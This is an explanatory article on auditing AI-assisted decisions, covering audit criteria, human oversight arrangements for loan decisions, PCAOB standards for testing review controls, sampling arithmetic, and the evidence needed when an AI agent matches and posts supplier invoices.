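# Auditing AI decisions: what evidence auditors need and who is accountable

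## What an audit tests and how people oversee AI decisions

In an audit, an independent person gathers evidence about a claim, compares it with a stated criterion, and reports a conclusion to people who rely on it. Auditors have long examined company accounts and public spending in this way. Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide who gets a loan, an insurance payment, a welfare benefit or a job interview, and auditors, courts and regulators have to examine those decisions too. Staff once checked each case before the decision took effect, but increasingly they supervise while the system's decisions take effect automatically. This changes what evidence exists afterwards and makes it harder to tell who is accountable for a mistake.

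### Claims, criteria and kinds of audit

The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) writes standards for national audit offices. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) describes auditing as objectively obtaining and weighing evidence to determine whether information or a state of affairs matches established criteria. An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, a responsible party that answers for the matter being examined, and the intended users of the report. Suppose a bank claims that its staff review every loan refusal before the letter goes out. The criterion for testing this claim may come from the bank's credit policy or a statute, and the evidence consists of files, logs, interviews and tests.

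*The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability as the characteristics of a suitable audit criterion. "Staff review refusals appropriately" is unsuitable because two auditors could apply it to the same file and disagree. Auditors can test a more specific rule, such as "An authorised officer records a reason before every refusal".

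Auditors' conclusions also differ in strength. With reasonable assurance, which INTOSAI describes as high but not absolute, the auditor states that the matter does or does not comply. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that the work done revealed no sign of non-compliance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) uses "audit" for an examination of past financial information that gives reasonable assurance and "review" for one that gives limited assurance.

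Outside accounting, people use the word more loosely. Five kinds of examination matter for AI decisions:

- In an external audit of accounts, an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, the objective that PCAOB's *AS 1000* sets for auditors of companies listed in the United States (the PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board).
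- Internal audit is an assurance and advisory service within an organisation, and the 2024 professional definition in *Standards Update* requires it to be independent and objective.
- In a public-sector audit, a national audit office or similar body examines a public body's accounts, its compliance with the law, or its economy, efficiency and effectiveness.
- In a bias audit, an independent evaluator tests whether a tool disadvantages particular groups, as New York City's Local Law 144 requires for some hiring software.
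- In a conformity assessment under the European Union's AI Act, either the company that built a high-risk system or an outside assessor, a "notified body", determines whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

These examinations differ most in how independent the examiner is. Internal auditors consider themselves independent, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) classes internal audits as self-assessment because the examiner and the organisation share interests. Most of the paper's authors work at BABL AI, a firm that carries out external audits, so they have an interest of their own. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that organisations rarely share internal audit results with outsiders. Both objections matter more to a rejected loan applicant than to the bank's board. ICAEW accepts that the three parties can exist inside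 one organisation, provided that the managers who run the operation and the board that receives the report are different people.

The AI audits described in published work are often not audits in the stricter sense. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine whole AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and looked more like evaluations. But more than 66 per cent of the audits reviewed were concepts or proposals, so the finding describes the research literature better than it describes practice.

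An auditor can also gather evidence either by testing the software, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or by judging whether the organisation ran its own tests properly, which is indirect verification. Lam and colleagues base their method on indirect verification, partly because auditors who run the tests are less independent of the results, but they concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

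### Controls and the audit trail

A control is a procedure meant to prevent errors or wrongdoing, or to detect them in time. The bank's rule that an officer must review each refusal is a review control, in which a person examines something and acts on what looks wrong. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of a company's controls over financial reporting, separates two properties of a control that also apply to lending. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or detect significant errors if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. A rule that leaves an officer ten seconds for each file is defective in design. Operating effectiveness is whether the control works in practice as designed, and whether the person who performs it has that competence and authority. Even a well-designed rule fails in operation if a trainee signs off refusals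 with the officer's password.

To test either property, an auditor usually needs an audit trail, the records from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision. For a loan, these would include the application, the data the bank obtained from elsewhere, the version of the software, its output, any change a person made to that output, and the letter to the applicant. In a walkthrough, which the PCAOB recommends, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to its final entry in the books, using the same documents and systems as the company's staff. If the trail has a gap, the auditor has to rely on asking people what they did, and under AS 2201 their answers alone are never sufficient evidence that a control works.

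Even complete records can prove little if someone could have altered them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats such records as no evidence at all. That standard is severe, and accountants routinely work with imperfect records, but the concern is reasonable when the organisation under audit also runs the logging system.

### One loan application under three arrangements

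In a hypothetical case, a self-employed plumber asks a bank for a loan to replace her van. The bank uses an outside supplier's software, so the bank is the system's deployer and the supplier is its provider. The software misreads her irregular income and returns "decline", although the bank's credit policy would have allowed the loan.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into four steps: monitoring the outputs, assessing the risk, deciding whether to step in, and intervening. For example, a radiologist notices a wrong AI finding, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Only the change to the report necessarily leaves a record. What the radiologist noticed and judged is recorded only if the hospital requires the radiologist to write it down, and the same is true for the bank's staff.

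Under case-by-case verification (a "human in the loop"), the plumber's refusal has no effect until a loan officer confirms it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this confirmation a gate, because the process yields no decision without it. The system records the officer's name, the time and the confirmation. If he reverses the output, it records the new result and perhaps a reason, but not whether he compared her bank statements with the income figure on the screen. Time stamps help a little, because an approval after three seconds is suspicious, but a file can stay open for twenty minutes without the officer reading it. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate when it becomes routine, but Baum and Laux hold that an officer who approves everything without judgement provides no oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this arrangement as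 the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises.

The other two arrangements are forms of supervised AI decision (a "human on the loop"), in which the software's output takes effect by default. Baum and Laux compare the supervisor to a switch, because the supervisor can redirect the process but is not needed for it to run. A gate and a switch can be hard to tell apart on a screen. If the officer does nothing, the refusal is blocked when he has to press "confirm", but it goes through when he has ten minutes to press "stop".

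Suppose first that people handle exceptions. The bank diverts some applications to an officer, such as those with missing data or those for large sums, and sends out the remaining decisions automatically. The officer also watches a dashboard and can suspend the system. The log then records each diverted case, what the officer did with it, and any suspension. The bank can also record who chose the conditions for diversion, a choice that may matter more than anything the officer does later. Watching without intervening leaves no entry, so the log is the same whether the officer watched attentively or was absent. Baum and Laux point out that such watching makes no causal difference to the individual decision, although it has value if the supervisor would have stopped a bad one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, this kind of monitoring works only if the supervisor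 has a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. The plumber's application has no missing data and asks for a modest sum, so it is not diverted to the officer. Her refusal is bad but looks usual, so an alert for unusual decisions would also miss it.

Alternatively, the bank sends all decisions out and reviewers check a sample afterwards. The records show which cases they drew, what they found, and what the bank changed, but not whether anyone looked at the other cases. If reviewers draw 200 cases at random from 10,000 each month, the plumber's application has a 2 per cent chance of being among them. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight and note that it acts on future decisions, since the one under review has already taken effect. If the bank held all letters back until the reviewers had finished, they could still stop her refusal, and the delay alone would not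 make the oversight asynchronous. One advantage of later review for an auditor is that it can itself produce a document. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a setting in which tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers, so each review produces a judgement that a second reader can check.

PwC's *Responsible AI*, advice from an accounting firm that sells AI auditing services, suggests that companies keep reviewers' annotations, approval workflows, exception logs, samples of output with evidence of human review, and documentation of overrides. Auditors may ask for all of these records. Annotations come closest to showing what a reviewer thought, while the others mostly show that the reviewer acted.

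### Three questions an auditor may ask

An auditor examining the plumber's refusal may want to know whether the decision was right, whether staff followed the procedure, or whether the human check made a difference. The auditor needs different evidence for each question.

An auditor can test whether the decision was right by having a second officer decide the same file under the credit policy without seeing the earlier result. Repayment records help only with loans that the bank granted, because refused applicants had no loan to repay. To test whether the bank followed its procedure, the auditor needs the approval log and proof that the people in it had the authority to approve. To work out what would have happened without the check, and so whether it made a difference, the auditor needs the software's output before anyone changed it and an independent way of knowing which outputs were wrong.

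An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An officer reviews them all and changes 30, but only 10 of those were wrong. Every file carries an authorised approval, so staff followed the procedure fully. The final decisions contain 60 errors: the 40 that the officer missed and the 20 that he introduced. This means 94 per cent of the decisions are right, compared with 95 per cent if the software had worked alone. The officer's override rate, the share of all outputs that he changed, is 3 per cent. His detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that he caught, is 20 per cent. An auditor who sees only the override rate cannot tell whether it is low because the software is good or because the officer is inattentive.

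Financial auditors already assess controls separately from results. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a company can have a material weakness in its controls even when its financial statements contain no material misstatement, because the severity of a weakness depends on what the controls could reasonably fail to catch. A control can also count as effective despite an occasional deviation. Correct loan decisions, like correct accounts, may result from luck rather than effective controls.

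Much of the evidence that organisations can easily produce concerns procedure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what a checklist for the AI Act might contain: the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI outputs (automation bias), has had adequate training, and has a stop button. An overseer could meet all three requirements and still catch no errors. As an alternative, the paper describes an empirical test in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Such a test is expensive, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after software updates or staff changes. Some harms also have no agreed right answer to test against,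 because definitions of fairness conflict. Although this is a position paper without data of its own, its distinction between the two kinds of evidence is sound, and a bank's completed checklist does not prove that its officers catch errors.

Even a good test result eventually goes out of date. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) observe that sign-offs and audit trails depend on reviewers who can still use them, and that reviewers lose this skill unless employers keep giving them substantial cases and showing them the system's failures.

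### Explaining, correcting and paying

Being accountable for a decision means having to explain it, correct it if it was wrong, and pay for the harm it caused. The plumber may want all three: the reason for the refusal, a fresh decision, and compensation for the jobs she lost while she had no van. Different parties may have to provide them. The loan officer, if there was one, can explain why he pressed "confirm" but may not be able to explain how the software produced its output. The provider can repair the software but cannot grant her a loan. The bank can reopen her case, and whether it owes her money depends on the applicable law. Audit standards allow for a similar division. INTOSAI recognises that responsible parties may be individuals or organisations, and that they may answer for the information, for managing the activity, or for acting on the auditor's recommendations.

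The duty to explain depends most directly on the audit trail. Wu and colleagues call accountability incomplete when an organisation assigns responsibility to someone who lacks the information to reconstruct the decision. To correct a decision, someone must find the error and have the authority to reverse it. Sampling decisions later can leave individual errors uncorrected, and a good audit report can hide this. Reviewers may discover a fault in how the software reads irregular incomes, and the bank may fix it for future applicants but let the plumber's refusal stand. A payment can compensate her even if no one explains or corrects the refusal.

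An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and others cannot properly hold any person or body to any of these duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The shop denied food to a person who was entitled to it, and no identifiable individual bore effective responsibility for the denial.

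## Invoices approved by people: the evidence auditors already require

Auditors of listed companies in the United States already have rules for testing whether a person's review works. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires these companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

A hypothetical manufacturer receives 40,000 supplier invoices a year. A clerk compares each invoice with the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy) and the receiving record (what arrived). If the three agree, she initials the invoice and posts it to the accounts for payment. Each month a finance manager compares a report of spending by category with the budget and with the same month a year earlier, looks into any difference above $50,000, and signs the report. The auditor has decided that errors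 totaling $1 million in a year would be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors.

### Testing the clerk's match

The clerk's initials are the easiest evidence to collect. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the predecessor of AS 2201, gives an example of almost the same control. The auditor picks 25 payments from January to September and looks for the clerk's signature or initials on each invoice. A clerk can sign after a cursory look, or without looking at all, so the auditor does not find the signatures persuasive enough and repeats the match, comparing each invoice with its order and receiving record and checking the arithmetic. The auditor later asks the clerk whether the control is still in place and walks through one December transaction.

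Auditors call this repetition re-performance. The PCAOB's AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control.

Whether 25 invoices are enough depends on the failure rate the auditor can tolerate. Suppose the clerk fails to apply the control properly to a share *p* of all invoices. If the auditor draws *n* invoices at random, the chance of finding no failure, or "deviation", is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 25 invoices, that chance is 10 per cent when (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.10, so *p* ≈ 0.088. After a clean sample of 25, the auditor can therefore have 90 per cent confidence that the deviation rate is no higher than about 8.8 per cent, or about 3,500 invoices a year at this company. The true rate may well be far lower, but the auditor cannot rule out 8.8 per cent from the sample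 alone.

The auditor needs more items for a tighter bound. If the true deviation rate is 5 per cent, the chance of finding no deviations in 59 invoices is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. A clean sample of 59 therefore bounds the rate at about 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The PCAOB's current standard on sampling, *AS 2315*, gives nearly the same figure. If the auditor can tolerate a 5 per cent rate, no deviations in 60 items may be good enough, but two may be too many, even though that is only 3.3 per cent of the sample. Two deviations give little reassurance because a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer about 42 per cent of the time if the true rate were 5 per cent. The total number of invoices in the year hardly affects these figures unless it is very small.

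The arithmetic only roughly fits the older worked example. In that example, the auditor selected payments haphazardly, without a random method, and expected no errors because of earlier tests at company level. The auditor would have tested more items after one exception and judged the control ineffective after a second.

The bound also applies only to what the auditor counted as a deviation. If the auditor counts missing initials, a clean sample shows that the clerk initials nearly every invoice. A clean sample when the auditor re-performs the match shows that nearly all the paid invoices were right, but this could be because the clerk catches errors or because the suppliers make few. Suppose 1 per cent of incoming invoices are wrong and the clerk initials all of them unread. There is still about a 78 per cent chance that a random sample of 25 payments would contain no wrong invoices and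 the clerk would pass.

AS 2201, the PCAOB's rule, guards against a similar mistake by requiring an auditor to test a control directly, rather than infer that it works because other tests found no errors in the accounts. Re-performing the check on error-free invoices comes close to making that inference, although it is still much better evidence than initials. To estimate the clerk's detection rate, the auditor would have to sample invoices as they arrived, because the clerk sends back the wrong ones she catches and they never reach the list of payments. If 1 per cent of invoices were wrong, the auditor would need about 2,500 of them to find 25 errors the clerk could have caught or missed.

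### Testing the manager's review

The manager does not look at individual invoices, so the auditor cannot test his review by matching documents. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) explains how to test such reviews, which it calls management review controls. The regulator's inspectors had examined 309 audits and found that in 46 of them (15 per cent), the audit firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. In 39 of those 46, it also lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. Weak testing of management reviews was one of several frequent causes, but the alert does not give its share.

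According to the staff, checking that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The auditor also has to find out what the review could catch and what the reviewer did.

The auditor first identifies the error that the review is supposed to catch. A manager's review is a more precise control if he looks for mistakes in the accounts than if he only explains why spending changed. For example, if steel costs rose by $70,000 and he explains the increase as "higher prices" without checking whether someone posted an invoice twice, he may miss a duplicate.

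Precision also depends on the level of detail. An overstatement of $60,000 in steel and an understatement of $55,000 in packaging nearly cancel out in the company's total, but both stand out in a report by category. The manager also needs a reliable expectation to compare the figures with. Last year's spending is a good guide for rent but a poor one for emergency repairs.

Errors below the $50,000 threshold can still add up to more than the $1 million materiality limit. If two categories each contain an error of $45,000 every month, neither reaches the threshold, but together they come to $1.08 million in a year. The company also cannot expect the manager's review to catch a single duplicated invoice for $4,000, so it still depends on the clerk for that. The manager has to do the review often enough to catch errors before they have a material effect, and a monthly review is generally more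 precise than one he does when he has time.

The auditor must test the controls over the spending report as well as the manager's use of it. If the query behind the report leaves out one warehouse, the manager can study the report carefully and never see that warehouse's invoices. PCAOB inspectors have found audit firms that tested a review but not the logic of the query that produced its data, or that ignored known weaknesses in the systems behind that data.

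The auditor also assesses whether the manager has the competence to recognise an implausible figure and the authority to have it corrected. For selected months, the auditor examines how the manager identified and investigated significant differences, what he concluded, and whether anyone corrected the accounts where necessary.

### The branch-controller example

The same PCAOB alert gives the example of a company with four similar branches. Each month the controller of each branch, its senior accountant, compares expenses such as wages, utilities and depreciation with the previous year and with the forecast. The controller investigates differences above a threshold set by the chief financial officer (CFO) and discusses the results with the CFO, who decides whether the accounts need correcting. Because this control covers several material accounts and more than one kind of error, the auditor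 rates its risk as higher and so needs more evidence.

The auditor first assesses the comparison's design, asking whether it addresses the relevant errors, whether last year's figures and the forecast are a sensible basis for expectations, whether the threshold is low enough, and whether the comparison is made often enough. The auditor also considers how competent the controllers and the CFO are, drawing partly on experience with them in earlier audits.

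For selected months, the auditor then obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis, and compares the results, including which differences each of them considered significant. If the auditor finds a large difference that the controller passed over, the control failed that month, even if the controller signed the analysis on time. The auditor also attends some of the meetings with the CFO or reads summaries of them, inspects what the CFO received, and evaluates the conclusions and any corrections.

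The branch figures and the forecasts both come from one centrally managed IT system. The auditor tests that system's controls along with those of the company's other financial systems. The example is a favourable case because these expenses are routine and predictable. The staff warned that for more complex accounts, comparisons with budgets may not be precise enough, and the auditor may have to test other controls too. The example also leaves open how many months to test.

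### What the current standard requires

The alert is staff guidance and creates no rules. Its authority comes from the standard it interprets, which the staff cited as Auditing Standard No. 5 and the PCAOB now publishes as AS 2201. That standard contains most of the alert's substance, including the tests of design and operation and the rule that higher risk calls for more evidence. It also distinguishes company-wide controls that are precise enough to catch material errors from those that are not. Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 alter one paragraph on planning and add another at the end, but do not change these requirements.

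The sentence about sign-offs and the list of factors that affect precision appear only in the alert. An auditor who accepts a signature as proof therefore does not break any rule that mentions signatures, but would struggle to show that the evidence was sufficient.

### Why managers' reviews are hard to evidence

Companies often find it hard to supply the evidence that auditors should obtain under these requirements. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) draws on 32 interviews, 24 with accounting staff at eight listed companies and eight with those companies' audit teams. It focuses on reviews that involve much subjective judgement, such as checking an asset's estimated value, which are harder to document than a comparison of monthly spending.

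The accounting staff said that each detailed record of a judgement led the auditors to ask more questions, and answering them required more records. Auditors believed that inspectors expected them to document the precision of every significant judgement in a review, and would assume that any unrecorded step had not been performed. Some audit files listed the schools that reviewers had attended. Fogarty and colleagues agree with the PCAOB's staff about signatures, since initials show that a reviewer saw a document but not how well they reviewed it. But they doubt that longer documents solve the problem.

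They suggest that auditors watch more reviews as they happen. An auditor who attends the meeting where managers debate an estimate may learn more than one who later reads the slides and calendar invitations. But managers may behave differently in front of an auditor, and the study mentions the risk that they will settle the matter privately beforehand. Observation also covers only the meetings the auditor attends.

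The study has an obvious slant. The Center for Audit Quality, which is affiliated with the American accountants' institute, commissioned it jointly with the research arm of an association of financial executives. Both groups would gain from lighter documentation demands, the eight companies volunteered, and the researchers interviewed no inspectors. The study is good evidence that people in these jobs find judgement difficult to document, but much weaker evidence that regulators ask for too much. Human review was imperfect even before AI. For instance, a reviewer under pressure to meet an earnings target can discount bad news, and a complete file may not show that this happened.

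### Replacing the clerk with a fixed rule

Suppose the manufacturer uses ordinary software instead of the clerk to match invoices. The program accepts an invoice for payment only if it finds an approved order and a record of the goods, and any difference in price or quantity is within a set tolerance.

The PCAOB's older standard has an example of this too, with a tolerance of 10 pieces or $1,000. The auditor, normally with company staff present, tries to record goods without an order, approve an invoice without a receipt, enter the same invoice twice, exceed the tolerance, and pay a supplier who is not on the company's list. The program refuses each time. One attempt of each kind is enough if the controls over changes to the program and access to it also work. An employee still follows up on the unmatched items every week. The auditor tests that work as a human control by watching the employee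 and re-performing several items from each of five weekly reports.

In later years the auditor may be able to skip even the single attempts by using a method that AS 2201 allows and the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The auditor first tests the automated control thoroughly to establish a baseline. The next year, the auditor tests the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and verifies that the automated control itself has not changed. If those tests succeed, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without testing its operation again. A reliable report of when the company's programs were compiled (turned from source code into the version that runs) is useful evidence. If the date has not changed since the baseline year, the program is probably the same. Benchmarking best suits stable software, especially a purchased package whose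 source code the company cannot alter.

Benchmarking is justified because a fixed rule treats the same input the same way every time. If the program rejects one invoice for exceeding the tolerance, it will reject every other invoice that exceeds the tolerance in the same way, so one test can cover thousands of cases. A clerk may match invoices carefully on Monday and carelessly on Friday, so the auditor samples her work and estimates her error rate. The justification also doesn't apply to software that can treat identical invoices differently while its program stays the same, as some AI agents can.

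The baseline test has to establish that the program's rule is correct, because the program will apply any error to every invoice. This would happen if someone set the tolerance at $10,000 when company policy says $1,000. The program also relies on data outside its code, such as the supplier list and the table of tolerances, and a change there can alter the result without changing the compilation date. New kinds of input can also make a control ineffective. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts, which stops being effective once the company begins to post credits. At the manufacturer, this could happen the first time a supplier sends a credit note for returned goods. The auditor therefore has to renew the baseline from time to time, even if nobody has changed the program.

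## Invoices posted by AI agents: what changes in the evidence

Suppose the manufacturer now receives 200,000 supplier invoices a year and replaces its clerks with an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out several steps towards a goal. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order and the receiving record, and proposes a match with a confidence score. Invoices that score above a threshold go straight into the accounts for payment, and the rest go into a queue for an employee to check. Most invoices therefore become supervised AI decisions, and only those in the queue still get case-by-case verification.

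### Where the errors end up

In this invented example, 180,000 invoices post automatically, and 0.5 per cent of those matches are wrong. The other 20,000 are harder, and 8 per cent of the agent's proposals for them are wrong. Reviewers catch 70 per cent of the wrong proposals they see.

| Route | Invoices | Wrong matches | Caught | Left in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic posting | 180,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
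| Human review | 20,000 | 1,600 | 1,120 | 480 |
| Total | 200,000 | 2,500 | 1,120 | 1,380 |

The reviewers detect 70 per cent of the errors in their queue but only 45 per cent of all errors, because 900 of the 2,500 never reach them. Those 900 make up almost two-thirds of the 1,380 errors that remain, and an auditor who tests only the reviewers has no evidence about them.

Better matching would remove more errors than better reviewing. Cutting the error rate of automatic postings from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent would remove 720 errors, compared with 320 if reviewers caught 90 per cent of the errors in their queue instead of 70. The company could also raise the threshold and send more invoices to the queue, but reviewers with twice as many invoices to check may catch a smaller share of the errors.

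The finance manager is unlikely to find the 900 errors in the monthly review. If each one overstates costs by $1,100, they total about $1 million a year, which is the auditor's materiality limit. Spread evenly over ten spending categories, they total about $8,000 a month in each, well below the manager's $50,000 threshold.

### Outputs as claims

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private body funded by five American accounting, finance and audit associations. Its current internal control framework dates from 2013. In February, COSO (2026) released voluntary guidance on applying that framework to generative AI, which produces new content such as text or code. COSO's definition of generative AI can include AI agents. Three professors, a Meta employee and an employee of the accounting firm EY wrote the guidance.

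Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026) observe in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* that these systems produce probabilistic outputs, which can be wrong even when stated confidently. A company should therefore treat each output as a claim that needs validation. At the manufacturer, the entry "matches order 4471, confidence 0.97" would, much like a clerk's initials, show that the matching step took place but not that the match is right.

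One of their examples closely resembles the manufacturer's agent. A reconciliation agent posts an entry automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue with enough context for a person to review it. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person and a log of the evidence. The company also samples new postings to confirm their accuracy and regularly monitors the model for changes in behaviour.

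The agent's confidence score is itself an output, and a score of 0.97 does not mean that 97 per cent of such matches are right. To validate the score, someone has to match a sample of high-scoring invoices without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the results to find what share the agent got right. Emett and colleagues also warn of "threshold creep". Staff who lower the threshold a little each month to shorten the queue could end up posting invoices in a range of scores that nobody has tested. The guidance therefore recommends that the people who configure the system should not also review its outputs, and that staff periodically re-perform reconciliations by hand.

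The guidance also advises companies to ask whether they need generative AI, since fixed rules may be more reliable. If suppliers send invoices in a standard electronic format, an ordinary matching program is easier to audit. An agent is more useful for scanned pages and unfamiliar layouts, but it may be less accurate on them. Emett and colleagues describe a legal team whose AI tool extracted contract clauses accurately from clean PDFs but much less accurately from scanned faxes.

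### When a company relies on AI

According to Emett and colleagues, how strict the evidence should be depends on whether the company relies on the AI. Under their working definition, a company relies on AI when management depends on its outputs as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works in practice.

In their example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. In their example of non-reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control re-performs the match for all items or a sample and documents the review and approval. *AI for ICFR*, an article by the accounting firm Crowe, makes a similar distinction between AI as a productivity aid and AI outputs that management relies on.

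A person approves the entries in both of COSO's examples, but approval alone does not show whether that person relied on the agent. At the manufacturer, a reviewer relies on the agent when they approve an entry after reading only its summary of the discrepancy, but not when they compare the purchase order with the receiving record themselves. The approval log looks the same either way, so the auditor may have to check which documents the reviewer opened or watch some reviews. Reliance is clearer for the automatic postings, because no employee looks at them before they take effect.

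The non-reliance example is too generous to companies that check only a sample. If an employee re-performs 60 of the 180,000 automatic matches, the company still relies on the agent for the other 179,940. Emett and colleagues allow lower expectations for evidence where there is no reliance, but a token sample should not exempt a company from the stricter requirements. A sample supports a conclusion about the unchecked items only if it is large enough to support the error rate the company claims.

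### The records

Emett and colleagues expect a company that relies on AI to document the prompt (the written instructions to the model), the configuration and the model version. They also expect it to explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and to keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. For processes with a significant impact, they suggest also logging outputs, system messages, parameters and plug-ins. They want documentation proportionate to the risk, so that the company can trace what happened without recreating the paperwork that the AI was meant to reduce.

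Suppose the auditor finds in February that the agent matched a July invoice for $14,200 to the wrong purchase order. If the company kept only the posting, running the invoice through the agent again proves little, because the vendor may have replaced the model in October and staff may have rewritten the prompt. With the July prompt, threshold, model version and output on file, the auditor can see what went into the agent and what came out, and can identify the other invoices that the same version processed.

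These records do not explain why the model produced the wrong match. In June 2025 Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator that oversees the PCAOB, named the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). A company using a generative model can retrace the inputs, settings and outputs, but usually cannot retrace the computation between them in a form an accountant could follow.

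An explanation of how the postings were sampled matters as much as the logs. A check of 200 postings is weak evidence if all 200 came from one supplier with simple invoices.

### Five ways to validate the agent

Emett and colleagues list five approaches, which companies can combine according to risk. All of them have blind spots at the manufacturer:

- Human review can range from re-performing every match to sampling exceptions. If the company samples only exceptions, it will never see the 900 errors among the automatic postings.
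- In performance testing, the company runs the agent on a test population, a set of invoices for which it already knows the right answers, including unusual ones. The results carry over only if the test invoices resemble the real ones.
- Multi-model validation compares the agent's outputs with those of an independent model or a fixed-rule program. If both make the same mistake, they will agree on the wrong match.
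- Data analytics can reveal anomalies or a gradual loss of accuracy. An error rate that has been 0.5 per cent since the first day will look normal.
- In third-party validation, an outsider reviews or certifies the model and its outputs. The outsider may have examined an earlier version or different kinds of invoices.

Financial Executives International, one of COSO's sponsors, published its own framework in June. FEI (2026) recommends the same approaches except third-party validation, and advises companies to validate outcomes rather than audit the inner workings of a "black box".

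Monitoring works better for sudden failures. Emett and colleagues describe an accounting team whose AI used past invoices to estimate expenses that suppliers had not yet billed. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI did not detect the change, and the month's expense was missing from the accounts. The month-end comparison exposed the omission, which still delayed the closing of the books and contributed to a correction the following month.

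### How many invoices to test

An auditor has to test far more items to confirm a very low error rate than to check a clerk's work. Suppose the company claims that fewer than 0.1 per cent of automatic postings are wrong. By the same calculation as for the clerk's invoices, the auditor needs about 3,000 randomly chosen postings without an error to support this with 95 per cent confidence, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05. If the auditor finds one error, the sample has to grow to about 4,750 with no further errors.

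A sample of 60 with no errors may be enough for a human control, but it would not rule out nearly 9,000 wrong postings out of 180,000. At the agent's true error rate of 0.5 per cent, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about 74 per cent of the time.

The 0.1 per cent limit is an assumption, and an auditor might accept a higher one if the amounts are small. The test is also difficult for good agents to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would have about a 78 per cent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 postings. Emett and colleagues expect companies to move from a single pass-or-fail measure towards tolerances for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other properties. For accuracy, this change is smaller than it sounds, because auditors already accept that an effective control can occasionally fail.

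Some auditors hope to avoid sampling. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member, now works for Oath, an audit firm that uses AI to test all of a client's transactions, according to The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*. She has a commercial interest in the method, though she names invented AI outputs and automation bias as her main concerns about it. Testing every invoice removes sampling uncertainty but introduces errors from the checking software. The auditor then needs evidence that the software works, which may still require people to check a sample.

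### Why last year's test is not enough

Benchmarking lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of software that has not changed. It works poorly for an AI agent, partly because the agent can produce different outputs for the same invoice. If the agent mismatches a certain kind of invoice 2 per cent of the time, a single test has a 98 per cent chance of missing the error. The auditor would need about 150 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Companies can reduce this variation through the model's settings, but two invoices that look alike to an accountant may still get different results.

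Auditors also find it harder to confirm that nothing has changed. A compilation date is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, its threshold, the documents it searches and a model that the vendor may update without notice. A vendor's update to its text-recognition software made the legal team's clause extraction worse. Quarterly monitoring flagged the problem, and the team restored the earlier version within 24 hours. But a quarterly check can leave a bad update in use for weeks, and a company that uses a model on the vendor's servers may be unable to restore an earlier version.

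The auditor therefore needs a separate test population for each version of the agent, or at least separate results for each version on a shared one. Suppose a faulty update runs for three days and mismatches 10 per cent of about 1,500 automatic postings. A random sample of 60 invoices from the whole year would contain, on average, less than one from those three days. Even with four stable versions that post 45,000 invoices each, the auditor would need to test nearly 3,000 invoices per version, or almost 12,000 in total, and find no errors to show that each version's error rate is below 0.1 per cent.

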